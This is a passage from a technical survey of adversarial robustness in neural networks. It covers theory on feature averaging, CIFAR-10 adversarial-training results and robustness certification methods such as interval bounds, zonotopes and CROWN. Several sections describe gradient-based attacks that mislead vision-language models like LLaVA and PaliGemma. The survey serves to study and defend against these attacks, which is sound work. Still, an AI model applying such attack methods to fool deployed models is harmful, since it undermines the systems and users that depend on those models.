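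The proof requires d to be at least of order k¹⁰, or roughly 10²⁰ input coordinates for 100 clusters, though Li and colleagues note that their conditions may not be the tightest possible. Their synthetic experiment suggests that the effect does not require such large inputs. With 10 clusters, 3,072 coordinates and 1,000 training examples, each positive unit aligned about equally with all five positive centres. At this size, the averaging network fails after a shift of about 17.5, while half the distance between centres is 39.

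Li and colleagues then labelled each training example with its cluster instead of only positive or negative. A network trained on these labels can learn to tell all k clusters apart, and its output can be converted back into a positive or negative answer. They proved that gradient descent then aligns each hidden unit with a single cluster centre. The resulting classifier is robust at a radius of order √d, the best possible order.

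The finer labels alone do not force this outcome. Li and colleagues construct a network that identifies every cluster correctly and is still fragile. Its score for cluster j is

max(0, (μⱼ + the sum of all centres with the same label as j) · x).

At the centre of a positive cluster, the correct score is 2d, the scores for the other positive clusters are d, and the scores for the negative clusters are zero. The correct score exceeds every other score by at least d, and the loss is close to zero. But each score contains the sum of many centres. With 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, a shift of less than 20 can change the answer from positive to negative. Gradient descent could in principle have reached this solution, so the robustness in the theorem comes from both the finer labels and the implicit bias.

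To test the idea on images, Li and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five. They took a network already trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its last layer with a small two-layer network, and trained only those two layers. They took each class's feature to be its average internal representation. When trained on the two group labels, the weights aligned about equally with all five classes of a group, whereas training on the ten original labels made each set of weights align mainly with one class. This experiment is weaker evidence than the synthetic one, because the earlier training had probably already separated the ten classes.

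In another experiment, they trained whole networks from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with either two or ten labels, and used PGD to attack both kinds on the two-group task. As the theory predicts, the networks trained with ten labels stayed more accurate as the attack radius grew.

Finer labels do not fully solve the problem for images, because networks for CIFAR-10 and SVHN normally train on all ten classes and are still fragile under ordinary training. Feature averaging could also happen within a class, for example across different kinds of dogs or different views of a truck, but these experiments do not test that.

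### Changing the activation or the optimiser

The bias toward averaging depends on the ReLU. Min and Vidal replaced the output max(0, w·x) of each hidden unit with

max(0, w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1),

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. For p = 1 this is the ordinary ReLU. They conjectured that for p of 3 or somewhat more, the same training on the same data, with the same two labels, aligns each unit with a single centre.

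The explanation concerns the beginning of training, when the weights are small and mainly change direction. A positive unit turns toward a weighted sum of the examples that activate it, with negative examples subtracted. With an ordinary ReLU, all these examples have equal weight, which favours the average of the positive centres. With p = 3, an example's weight is proportional to the squared cosine of its angle to the unit. If the cosine is 0.2 for one centre and 0.1 for another, the closer centre has four times the weight. The unit turns toward that centre, which further increases the difference in weight.

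A higher power also makes the finished network more robust. Suppose each of the 100 units matches one centre, scaled so that its input is 1 at that centre. The shift of length 10 lowers the correct unit's input to 0.99 and raises the inputs of the 50 negative units to 0.01. After cubing, the correct unit contributes 0.97 and the negative units together contribute 0.00005. The power suppresses many small changes in input, as the negative bias does in the network of Frei and colleagues. Min and Vidal proved that, for small clusters, such a network withstands shifts of up to about half the distance between centres.

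In simulations with 10 clusters, they found that networks with p = 1 learned the two averages and networks with p = 3 learned all ten centres. They also trained networks to tell odd from even MNIST digits, and to sort photographs from the 256 categories of Caltech256 into ten arbitrary groups. On both tasks, networks with larger p were more robust and slightly more accurate. But on MNIST the units did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the improvement there.

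A year later, *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proved part of the conjecture. (GMMs are Gaussian mixture models, the kind of clustered data used here.) Gradient flow on a two-layer network with a polynomial ReLU finds an optimally robust classifier for orthogonal clusters, without any adversarial examples in training. Minimising the average loss therefore does not always lead to a fragile network, even when the training data contain only the two labels.

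The choice of optimiser can also affect the result. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares gradient descent with Adam, a variant that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. On a synthetic problem with normally distributed clusters, a two-layer ReLU network trained with gradient descent learned a linear classifier with a smaller margin than necessary, while one trained with Adam learned a nonlinear classifier closer to the optimal one. The paper studies misleading features and changes in the data, so it does not establish that Adam protects against attacks.

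A bias toward robust solutions also helps only if training reaches them in a reasonable time. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies an ordinary ReLU network with two hidden units and two training points, at −1 and +1. The most robust boundary is at 0, and gradient descent converges to it. But for almost all starting weights, the distance between the boundary and 0 shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. Halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

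### Whether training causes the fragility

Networks can be fragile before any training. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that, for a convolutional network with random weights and a given input x, one gradient step changes the sign of the output with probability at least 95%. The step's length is of order ‖x‖/√d if most coordinates of x are not close to zero. This is essentially the smallest distance possible, since even a random linear function usually needs a shift of that order. Earlier theorems established similar results for fully connected ReLU networks.

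The proof compares the size of the output with its slope. With high probability, the output at x is at most some constant a, the slope is at least some constant C, and the slope changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. If the output is positive, moving x downhill by 2a/C lowers it by at least (2a/C) · (2C/3) = 4a/3, which makes it negative. The theorem covers smooth variants of the ReLU, but not the ReLU itself, and it assumes a fixed number of layers.

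It is unclear how much this explains about trained networks. A random network's outputs are arbitrary, so an attack on it does not cause errors on inputs it had learned to classify correctly. Vardi and colleagues also point out that properties of random networks may not hold after training.

In the example with 100 clusters, gradient descent makes the network more robust, but far less robust than it could be. The inputs have a length of about 100, and a random network typically changes its answer after a shift of about 1. The averaging network withstands shifts of up to 10, and the best possible network up to 71.

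But the random start does not explain the remaining fragility, because the theorem of Frei and colleagues applies to any starting weights from which gradient flow fits the data. Even if training started from their robust network, with its weights scaled up until the average loss is below 1/n, gradient flow would still converge to a network that satisfies the KKT conditions. With enough clusters, all such networks are fragile, so training would eventually destroy the robustness the network started with. This might take impractically long, since Li and colleagues note that convergence to such a solution can be as slow as 1/ln t.

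## CIFAR-10: what changes when training uses perturbed images

The theorems about weak features and clusters describe artificial data. The most detailed evidence for photographs comes from CIFAR-10. This dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as cats, horses and trucks. Since 2017, researchers have used it to measure how much robustness a network gains when training lowers an estimate of the worst-case loss instead of the average loss.

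### Robustness after standard training

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255. The usual radius is ε = 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, so each of the 3,072 values can rise or fall by up to 8 levels, or about 3% of the full range. A grey pixel with the values (128, 128, 128) can become (120, 120, 136), which is slightly bluer. If no value is within 8 levels of 0 or 255, each can take 17 values, and the attacker can choose from 17^3072 images, or about 10^3780.

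RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, tests networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. These include improved versions of PGD and a random search that needs no gradients. The leaderboard's network with standard training classifies 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly, but 0.0% under AutoAttack. Its robust and certified accuracy must therefore be practically zero.

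Other networks do little better. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of many image classifiers, AutoAttack reduces nearly all those without robust training to below 10% accuracy.

### Learning from wrong labels

These networks must use patterns that predict the class of ordinary images but that a small change can reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether such patterns are quirks of a particular network or really exist in the data. They built a new training set from CIFAR-10:

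1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each training image, pick a target class at random.
3. Use PGD to change the image slightly so that the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Put the changed image into the new training set and label it with the target class.

About nine in ten of the new labels look wrong to a person. For example, a clear picture of a dog might be labeled "cat". Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on this set in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, while random guessing would give 10%.

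The targets are random, so what a person sees in the new training images is unrelated to the labels. The new network must therefore have learned from the small changes, which must contain patterns that also occur in real images of the target class. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features. The ten thousand weak features in the model of Tsipras and colleagues are an artificial example.

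The small changes might also contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features. To address this, Ilyas and colleagues built a second set in which the target depended on the original class. For example, all cats might get the label "deer". A network that relied on the visible animal would learn to call cats deer and get almost every test image wrong. The network they trained on this set classified 43.7% of the test images correctly.

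The main criticism of the experiment is that it does not show that all adversarial examples work this way. In a reply titled *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran modified the attack to find changes that fooled one network but not others. Training on these images with their target labels did not produce a network that could classify ordinary images, so some adversarial examples depend on quirks of one network. The original experiment still helps explain changes that fool many networks. It does not show that a network needs these features for high accuracy, which leaves open whether a robust and equally accurate classifier exists.

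### Adversarial training

Adversarial training tries to make such features useless during training. In the version that Mądry and colleagues introduced in 2017, each round has an inner search for bad changes and an outer update of the weights:

1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. Keep the weights fixed, and run PGD on each image to find a change δ within radius ε that gives a high loss.
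3. Keep the changes fixed, and adjust the weights to lower the mean loss on the changed images.
4. Go on to the next batch, and run PGD again with the new weights.

If w stands for the weights and η for the step size, the update in step 3 is

w ← w − η · ∇_w (mean of L(f_w(x + δ), y)).

If δ is the worst allowed change and no other is equally bad, Danskin's theorem implies that the gradient computed with δ held fixed is also the gradient of the worst-case loss, even though changing the weights also changes which δ is worst.

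PGD does not always find the worst change. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, point out that adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Training can reduce this bound by making the network more robust or by making the attack fail while nearby errors remain.

The second outcome is common when the inner search is FGSM, which takes only one step. FGSM always moves as many coordinates as it can by the full ε, so a network can learn to classify the resulting image correctly while misclassifying images closer to the original. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) gives an example at the larger radius of 12/255, where a network trained with FGSM had 80.23% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack.

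Using several steps makes this failure much less likely but takes more computation, because each step requires a forward and backward pass through the network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that each round of training with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as a round of standard training.

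### Progress since 2017

Mądry and colleagues' network has an accuracy of 87.14% on unaltered images and 44.04% under AutoAttack. Compared with a network given standard training, its accuracy is about 8 percentage points lower on unaltered images and 44 points higher under attack.

The later gains came from larger networks, longer training and, above all, millions of artificial images from image generators. In 2026, RobustBench still ranked a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues first. Wu, Song and colleagues reported a slightly higher result, which is not on the leaderboard, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They replaced the usual convolutional network with a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how the patches relate to one another.

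| Network | Weights | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 36 million | none | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 46 million | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 366 million | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 302 million | 50 million | 95.76% | 74.97% |

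The best certified accuracies at this radius are much lower.

Robust networks still make more mistakes on unaltered images than the best standard ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard average 93.65% accuracy on these images, compared with 99.50% for the best standard network, so they make about thirteen times as many mistakes. Part of the difference comes from architecture, so Bunzel also compared 41 robust networks with standard networks of the same architecture. The robust ones were 7.92 percentage points less accurate on average.

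This drop in accuracy on unperturbed images is consistent with the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, but it does not prove that robustness must reduce accuracy on photographs. The drop on CIFAR-10 has shrunk as researchers have added training images.

### Robust learning needs more data

Even with the best training methods, networks misclassify about a quarter of the test images under attack. One reason is that a network may need far more examples to learn a robust classifier than an accurate one. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a simple problem in which each example is a fixed vector θ multiplied by its label, +1 or −1, plus normally distributed noise.

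Suppose θ has 10,000 coordinates, each +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A learner sees a single labelled example, multiplies it by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is mostly noise, but the errors largely cancel when the classifier adds up all the coordinates. On a new example, the score favours the correct label by about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

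An attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.5 can lower the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights. This sum is about 40,700, because noise creates large positive and negative weights, whose absolute values do not cancel. The score falls by about 20,350, so the classifier is almost always wrong.

If the learner instead averages ten examples, the noise shrinks and the weights' absolute values add up to only about 15,100. The attack now lowers the score by about 7,500, and under this attack the classifier is right more than 99% of the time. Robustness took several more examples than clean accuracy, which needed only one.

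Schmidt and colleagues proved that the difference grows with the number of coordinates d. If the noise grows like d^(1/4), one example can still be enough for high clean accuracy. But any learning method needs at least on the order of ε²√d / ln d examples to be robust.

Wu and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. They trained the same vision transformer on different mixtures of real and generated images and attacked it with 40 steps of PGD. With only real images, it reached 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% under attack. When nine out of ten training images were generated, these figures rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. Vision transformers need unusually large amounts of data, so the effect is probably smaller for other networks.

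Convolutional networks also improved greatly, though. On RobustBench, the best result for one large architecture rose from 57.14% in 2020, when training used only CIFAR-10's own images, to 70.69% in 2023, when training used 50 million generated images. Other details of the training also changed between the two results.

The generators had learned from the CIFAR-10 training images, so they added variety without any new photographs. It is not fully clear why this helps so much.

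### Robustness on training images and test images

With too little data, adversarial training also overfits in a way that standard training mostly avoids. Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) that after a certain point, further training makes a network more robust on the training images but less robust on the test images. Stopping at that point was about as effective as most of the improved training methods published since 2017. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, this robust overfitting occurs even when the inner search is strong.

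For several years, the standard remedy was to set aside some images, regularly attack the network on them during training, and keep the version that withstood these attacks best. Wu and colleagues could skip this because they had 50 million generated images. When they trained their large network five times longer, its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from about 72% to 75%.

### Limits of scale and ambiguous images

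Bartoldson and colleagues examined how far more data and larger networks could take adversarial training. They trained convolutional networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted a formula of the type

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The other letters are constants that they estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while E remains. Better generated images lower both B and E.

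The fitted formula predicts that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Getting close to that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat more than 10^21 for the study's best network. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data and covers only one family of networks. The transformer of Wu and colleagues, which is outside that family, did slightly better with fewer weights and fewer distinct images. Still, the estimate suggests that improving through scale alone would take a very large amount of computation.

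Bartoldson and colleagues then checked whether the images themselves caused the remaining 10%. AutoAttack had made their best network fail on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, tried to label the attacked versions. The people labeled about 64% correctly on average, 25 points lower than on the unaltered versions.

The team called an attacked image invalid if at most one of the four people labelled it correctly, and not with high confidence. This applied to 727 images, some of which no longer showed any clear object. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, for example because a horse now looked like a different animal.

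If people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the limit that the formula predicts. The agreement may be partly a coincidence, given the small number of people and the long extrapolation. The 90.46% figure also does not measure how robust people are, because the attack was designed to fool the network. An attack designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further.

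Ambiguity explains only a minority of the failures. Without the 727 invalid images, the network's accuracy under attack would rise from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people would rise to 96.46%. For the other 1,902 failures, at least some people could still see the correct answer.

The invalid images do weaken the argument, based on Yang and colleagues' distance measurements, that CIFAR-10 allows a perfect robust classifier. A change of 8 levels can apparently turn some images in the dataset into ones that people place in another class. These altered images may never occur as real photographs, but the worst-case loss still includes them and counts the original labels as correct.

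The most robust networks still differ greatly from people in what they recognise. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that the image showed a particular class, such as a cat. They estimated the number of independent directions in which such images vary. It was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a network with standard training and about 250 for the most robust networks, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class.

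Most of these images look like noise to people, although some from the most robust networks are recognisable as horses, dogs and deer. If the images that a network confidently classifies as cats extend in almost every direction, other images are likely to be close to one of them. Across 18 networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that those with fewer such directions tended to be more accurate under attack. This correlation does not show that reducing the number of directions would make a network robust.

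### Attacks that are too weak

A weak attack can overstate robustness on CIFAR-10, as it does on MNIST. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that an adversarially trained network had 51.98% accuracy under FGSM, 46.74% under ten steps of PGD, 45.91% under forty steps, and 43.64% under a newer attack called BETA. Even PGD with many steps can overstate robustness. One training method in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* gave 51.31% accuracy under fifty steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

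The error can be much larger with gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker. Suppose a network rounds every pixel value before using it. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. The network may still be wrong at many points within the radius. An attacker can find them by searching randomly, by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, or by trying images that fooled a similar network.

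RobustBench lists several defences whose accuracy fell under closer testing. Four published defences are less than 2% accurate under AutoAttack. AutoAttack can also be too weak. One network scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but 64.20% when researchers also tested it on perturbed images made by attacking the network it was based on. Another scored 75.28%, which would have put it in first place, but a version of PGD adapted to its design reduced this to 73.10%.

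Measuring accuracy at several values of ε can reveal some weak attacks. A larger radius allows every change that a smaller one allows, so robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows. If the measured accuracy rises, the attack has probably missed perturbations that would fool the model. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, used PGD to attack two models that answer questions about images. The accuracy of one, Llama 3.2 Vision, rose from 33.0% at ε = 8/255 to 36.2% at 16/255.

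The accuracy of the other model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, fell only from 87.4% to 79.0% at 8/255. It still answered 51.4% of the questions correctly at 255/255, where the attacker could replace the picture with any other. A model can guess some answers from the question alone, but such an attacker should be able to mislead it more often. Fox and colleagues used at most 30 steps and acknowledged that other attacks might reveal more. Their figures are therefore poor evidence that these models are robust.

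### Larger vision models

Modern vision models learn from far more images than CIFAR-10 contains, but without adversarial training they can still be fragile. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model trained without labels on a very large image collection. The smallest version of the model, with a small added classifier for everyday objects, had an accuracy of 94.89%. At ε = 3/255, less than half the usual radius for CIFAR-10, 50 steps of PGD reduced this to 0.00%. The same kind of attack also made the model almost useless for finding similar images and estimating distances in a scene.

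They also attacked PaliGemma, a model with about 3 billion weights that answers questions about images. The attacker chose changes to the image only to distort the output of the model's image encoder, without using the question. On questions that did not ask for a number or a yes-or-no answer, accuracy fell from 77.12% to 51.79% under PGD and to 32.70% under the strongest attack. An attack that also used the question and the correct answer might do more damage.

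Scale has therefore not removed the problem in these models, though the test does not cover the largest commercial ones. Their weights are secret, so outside researchers cannot compute the gradients that PGD needs. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 vision models in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* and found that larger ones were harder to fool with visible changes, such as geometric patterns over the picture. Ten times as much training data reduced the attacks' success rate by only about 3 percentage points on average. These attacks did not search for the worst small change, so the results are weak evidence about robustness within a fixed radius.

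Adversarial training is much harder to apply at this scale because it would multiply the computation needed for training, and many products reuse an existing vision model without changing its weights. Belousov and colleagues instead reduced each colour in the image to three levels, spread the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels and blurred the result. This raised DINOv2's accuracy under their strongest attack from 0.39% to 79.55%, but its accuracy on unperturbed images fell to 90.83%. Because the rounding hides gradients, they also tried attacks that approximate the rounding, and they report that the defence still worked.

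## Small networks that are robust but hard to certify

Two networks with a single input x show how a proof can fail on a robust network. Each outputs one number, the margin of the correct class, for x from −1 to 1. A network is robust on this interval if its output stays above zero.

The first will be called the tent network because of the shape of its graph. It computes

1.25 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

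where ReLU(z) means max(0, z). This equals 1.25 − |x|, so the output falls from 1.25 in the middle to 0.25 at both ends. The other, the flat network, computes

0.25 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

with two separate units that happen to be identical. Its output is always 0.25. Both networks are therefore robust with a lowest margin of 0.25, but common verifiers fail on one or both of them.

### Interval rules

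Interval bound propagation uses one rule for affine layers and one for ReLU units. To find the lowest possible output of an affine function, the verifier uses the lower bound of every input with a positive weight and the upper bound of every input with a negative weight. For the highest output, it does the opposite. If x₁ is between 5 and 10 and x₂ is between 20 and 30, then 3x₁ + 2x₂ is between 55 and 90, and 3x₁ − 2x₂ is between −45 and −10. A ReLU's output never decreases when its input increases, so an input interval [l, u] becomes the output interval [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

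In the tent network, x and −x both have the interval [−1, 1], so both ReLU outputs have the interval [0, 1]. The last layer subtracts both from 1.25. The lower bound is

1.25 − 1 − 1 = −0.75,

and the proof fails. The bound would be correct if both units could output 1 at the same time, but one needs x = 1 for this and the other needs x = −1. The intervals for the two units are exact. The error arises because the box around them contains every combination of their values.

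This error can occur without a ReLU. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the example of a network computing x + (−x). The output is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1 the interval rules give [−1, 1], because they treat x and −x as unrelated numbers.

A verifier can also lose track of a relation between values in the last step. Singh and colleagues show this with the two-input network from the opening example. It computes p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its scores are p + q + 0.5 and 2p − q − 1. They let x₁ range from 0 to 0.6 and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.7. Boxes put p between 0.1 and 1.3 and q between 0 and 0.5, so the first score is between 0.6 and 2.3 and the second between −1.3 and 1.6. These intervals overlap, so the proof fails.

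But the first score is lowest when p is 0.1 and the second is highest when p is 1.3, and p cannot have both values at once. If the verifier subtracts the two formulas before it inserts any bounds, the margin is 1.5 − p + 2q, and the same boxes give a lower bound of 1.5 − 1.3 = 0.2. This bound proves robustness and is the exact minimum, which the network reaches at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.7. Subtracting first is a common technique, and *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) builds it into the last layer of the network.

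This remedy works only for the last layer. Mirman and colleagues illustrate what can happen in earlier ones with a robust one-input network. They pass three neighbouring input intervals through it:

| Input interval | Output interval computed with boxes |
|---|---|
| −3 to −1 | −1 to 1 |
| −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 to 3 | −1 to 1 |

Each output interval contains both positive and negative numbers, so it does not establish a class. The three intervals are also identical, so they do not show which part of the input range they came from. The boxes for two of the inputs already overlap after the second affine layer, although the exact values do not. A tent network with 1 in place of 1.25 has the same problem on the middle interval, where its outputs are between 0 and 1 but boxes give −1 to 1. Mirman and colleagues proved that for some simple tasks no choice of weights can avoid such failures.

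Lost relations also matter in practical systems. Le, Duong and colleagues (*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, 2026) verified a network that reconstructs images from radio signals. An error in the receiver's estimate of the channel rotates all the signal's symbols by the same unknown angle. If the verifier gives each symbol its own interval, it also has to cover signals in which the symbols rotate by different angles. For angles of up to 10 degrees, the verifier certified 19 cases as safe with separate intervals and 192 with the shared rotation as the input.

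### Zonotopes and linear bounds

A verifier can keep some of these relations by describing each unit with a formula instead of two numbers. In a zonotope, the formula is a constant plus multiples of noise symbols e₁, e₂ and so on, each between −1 and 1. Two units that depend on the same input share a noise symbol. Affine layers cause no error, because the verifier can add and scale the formulas exactly. For x + (−x), it gets e₁ − e₁ = 0.

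The ReLU needs more care. If its input z has the bounds l and u, there are three cases:

- If l is at least 0, the output is z, and the formula stays the same.
- If u is at most 0, the output is 0.
- If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is unstable. Its graph has a bend inside the interval, so no single linear formula describes it exactly.

For an unstable unit, the verifier encloses the graph between two parallel lines with the slope λ = u/(u − l). The lower line is λz, and the upper one is λz + μ, where μ = −l·u/(u − l). A new noise symbol represents the position between them:

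ReLU(z) = λz + μ/2 + (μ/2)·e.

For l = −1 and u = 1, both λ and μ are 1/2. The two ReLU outputs of the tent network are then

0.5e₁ + 0.25 + 0.25e₂ and −0.5e₁ + 0.25 + 0.25e₃.

When the last layer subtracts both from 1.25, the e₁ terms cancel. The result, 0.75 − 0.25e₂ − 0.25e₃, ranges from 0.25 to 1.25. This is the exact range of the tent network, so the proof succeeds.

Boxes can still give a tighter bound than zonotopes. In the example of Singh and colleagues, a zonotope gives a lower bound of about 0.12 for the margin, while boxes give 0.2 if the subtraction is done first. The zonotope's lower line λz is negative when z is negative, so the zonotope includes negative outputs that no ReLU can produce. The box excludes them because its lower bound for the ReLU is 0.

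DeepPoly and CROWN, two closely related methods, do not require the two lines to be parallel. For an unstable unit, the upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u), as it does for the zonotope. The lower line can be αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. DeepPoly sets α to either 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines.

To bound the output, the verifier works backwards from the last layer and replaces each ReLU with one of its lines. This is called back-substitution. For a lower bound on the output, it uses the lower line if the ReLU has a positive weight and the upper line if the weight is negative. Both weights are negative in the tent network, so the output is at least

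1.25 − (0.5x + 0.5) − (−0.5x + 0.5) = 0.25.

The verifier substitutes the bounds for x only at the end, after the two terms with x have cancelled. Boxes fail because they replace x with numbers in the first layer, before the terms can cancel.

### Two identical units

The flat network is harder. Boxes give 0.25 + 0 − 1 = −0.75. With linear bounds, the verifier needs a lower line for the unit that it adds and an upper line for the unit that it subtracts. The output is at least

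0.25 + αx − (0.5x + 0.5) = −0.25 + (α − 0.5)x.

For x between −1 and 1, the lowest value of this expression is −0.25 − |α − 0.5|. With a slope of 0 or 1, the bound is −0.75, no better than with boxes. The best slope is 1/2, which gives −0.25. A zonotope also gives −0.25, since its lower line has this slope. The area between the lines equals 1 for every slope, so it can't be used to choose the best one. α-CROWN, a later method, adjusts the slopes by gradient descent to improve the final bound. It can find the slope of 1/2, but the proof still fails.

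The triangle relaxation uses both extreme lower lines at once. It describes an unstable unit with output a by three inequalities:

- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Together they form a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). According to *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), the triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph, the smallest convex region that contains the graph. A verifier that uses it usually has to solve a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints.

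Even the full triangle does not prove that the flat network is robust. At x = 0, it allows the added unit to output 0 and the subtracted unit to output 0.5, so it allows a network output as low as 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. No other x gives a lower bound, because the bound at x is −0.25 + |x|/2.

A single triangle would not cause an error in a network with one input and one ReLU, because a linear output is lowest at a corner and the ReLU actually takes the values at all three corners. The error arises in the flat network because the verifier can choose a different point in each triangle. Relaxing the unstable units creates slack, and without the relation between the two units, the verifier can use this slack in opposite directions. Eliminating the slack or restoring the relation would be enough for a proof.

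One way to get a tighter lower bound is to bound the two units jointly. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) describes multi-neuron relaxations, which compute the convex hull of the inputs and outputs of several units together. In the flat network, the two outputs are equal for every x, so they are also equal everywhere in the joint convex hull, and the lower bound becomes 0.25. This works only if the verifier also encodes the fact that the two units have the same input.

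The other way is to split the interval at x = 0 and prove each half separately. Both units output 0 when x is between −1 and 0, and output x when it is between 0 and 1. Both are therefore stable on each half, so linear bounds are exact and give 0.25 on each. Branch and bound, the basis of many complete verifiers, repeats such splits as needed.

Splitting the input at 0 does not improve the box bound for the flat network. On the half from 0 to 1, each unit still has the interval [0, 1], and the lower bound is still −0.75. The remaining error comes entirely from losing the relations between the units. Smaller pieces reduce this error, because a piece of width w gives a lower bound of 0.25 − w. Five pieces of width 0.2 would be enough to certify this half.

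| Method | Lower bound, tent network | Lower bound, flat network |
|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Boxes | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Linear bounds, lower slope 0 or 1 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Linear bounds, lower slope 1/2 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Zonotope | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Triangle for each unit | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Both units jointly | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Boxes after a split at 0 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Linear bounds after a split at 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

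The flat network is artificial, and a program could simplify it by merging its identical units. But the same failure occurs when the units are merely similar, as in the network 0.25 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.1). Its lowest output is 0.15, while the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.30.

### How errors grow with depth, width and radius

The errors in these examples are at most 1, but in larger networks they can become so large that the bounds are useless. Lost relations alone can cause this, even in a network without ReLUs. Suppose each layer replaces two numbers with their sum and their difference. Two such layers turn (x, y) into (2x, 2y), because (x + y) + (x − y) = 2x and (x + y) − (x − y) = 2y. If x and y can each change by ε, each output can change by 2ε.

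The box bound on each number's change is 2ε after one layer and 4ε after two, because the interval rule adds the changes and never cancels them. After ten layers, the outputs can change by at most 32ε, but the box bound is 1,024ε. For ε = 0.01, these are 0.32 and 10.24. If one of these outputs were a margin with an unperturbed value of 5, the network would be very robust, but boxes could not prove it.

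Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, give the general formula. For a network of affine layers with the weight matrices W₁ to W_L, the largest changes in the outputs are

exactly |W_L · … · W₁| · ε, and with boxes |W_L| · … · |W₁| · ε,

where the bars make every entry of a matrix positive and ε is the vector of allowed input changes. The exact calculation multiplies the matrices first, so positive and negative terms can cancel. The box calculation removes the signs in every layer.

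The box becomes looser as the network gets wider. If the weights are random, a sum of d terms with mixed signs typically grows like √d, while the sum of their absolute values grows like d. Mao and colleagues calculated that in a two-layer network with 500 hidden units and normally distributed weights, the exact range is on average about 0.056 times as wide as the box, so the box is about 18 times too wide. For six layers of this width, their theorem implies a factor of at least 5,700.

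These figures are for untrained networks without ReLUs, but the problem persists after training. Mao and colleagues measured the same ratio in a small convolutional network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255. It was 0.001, meaning the boxes were about a thousand times too wide. The measurement used extremely small perturbations, at which no ReLU is unstable, so it includes only the error from lost relations.

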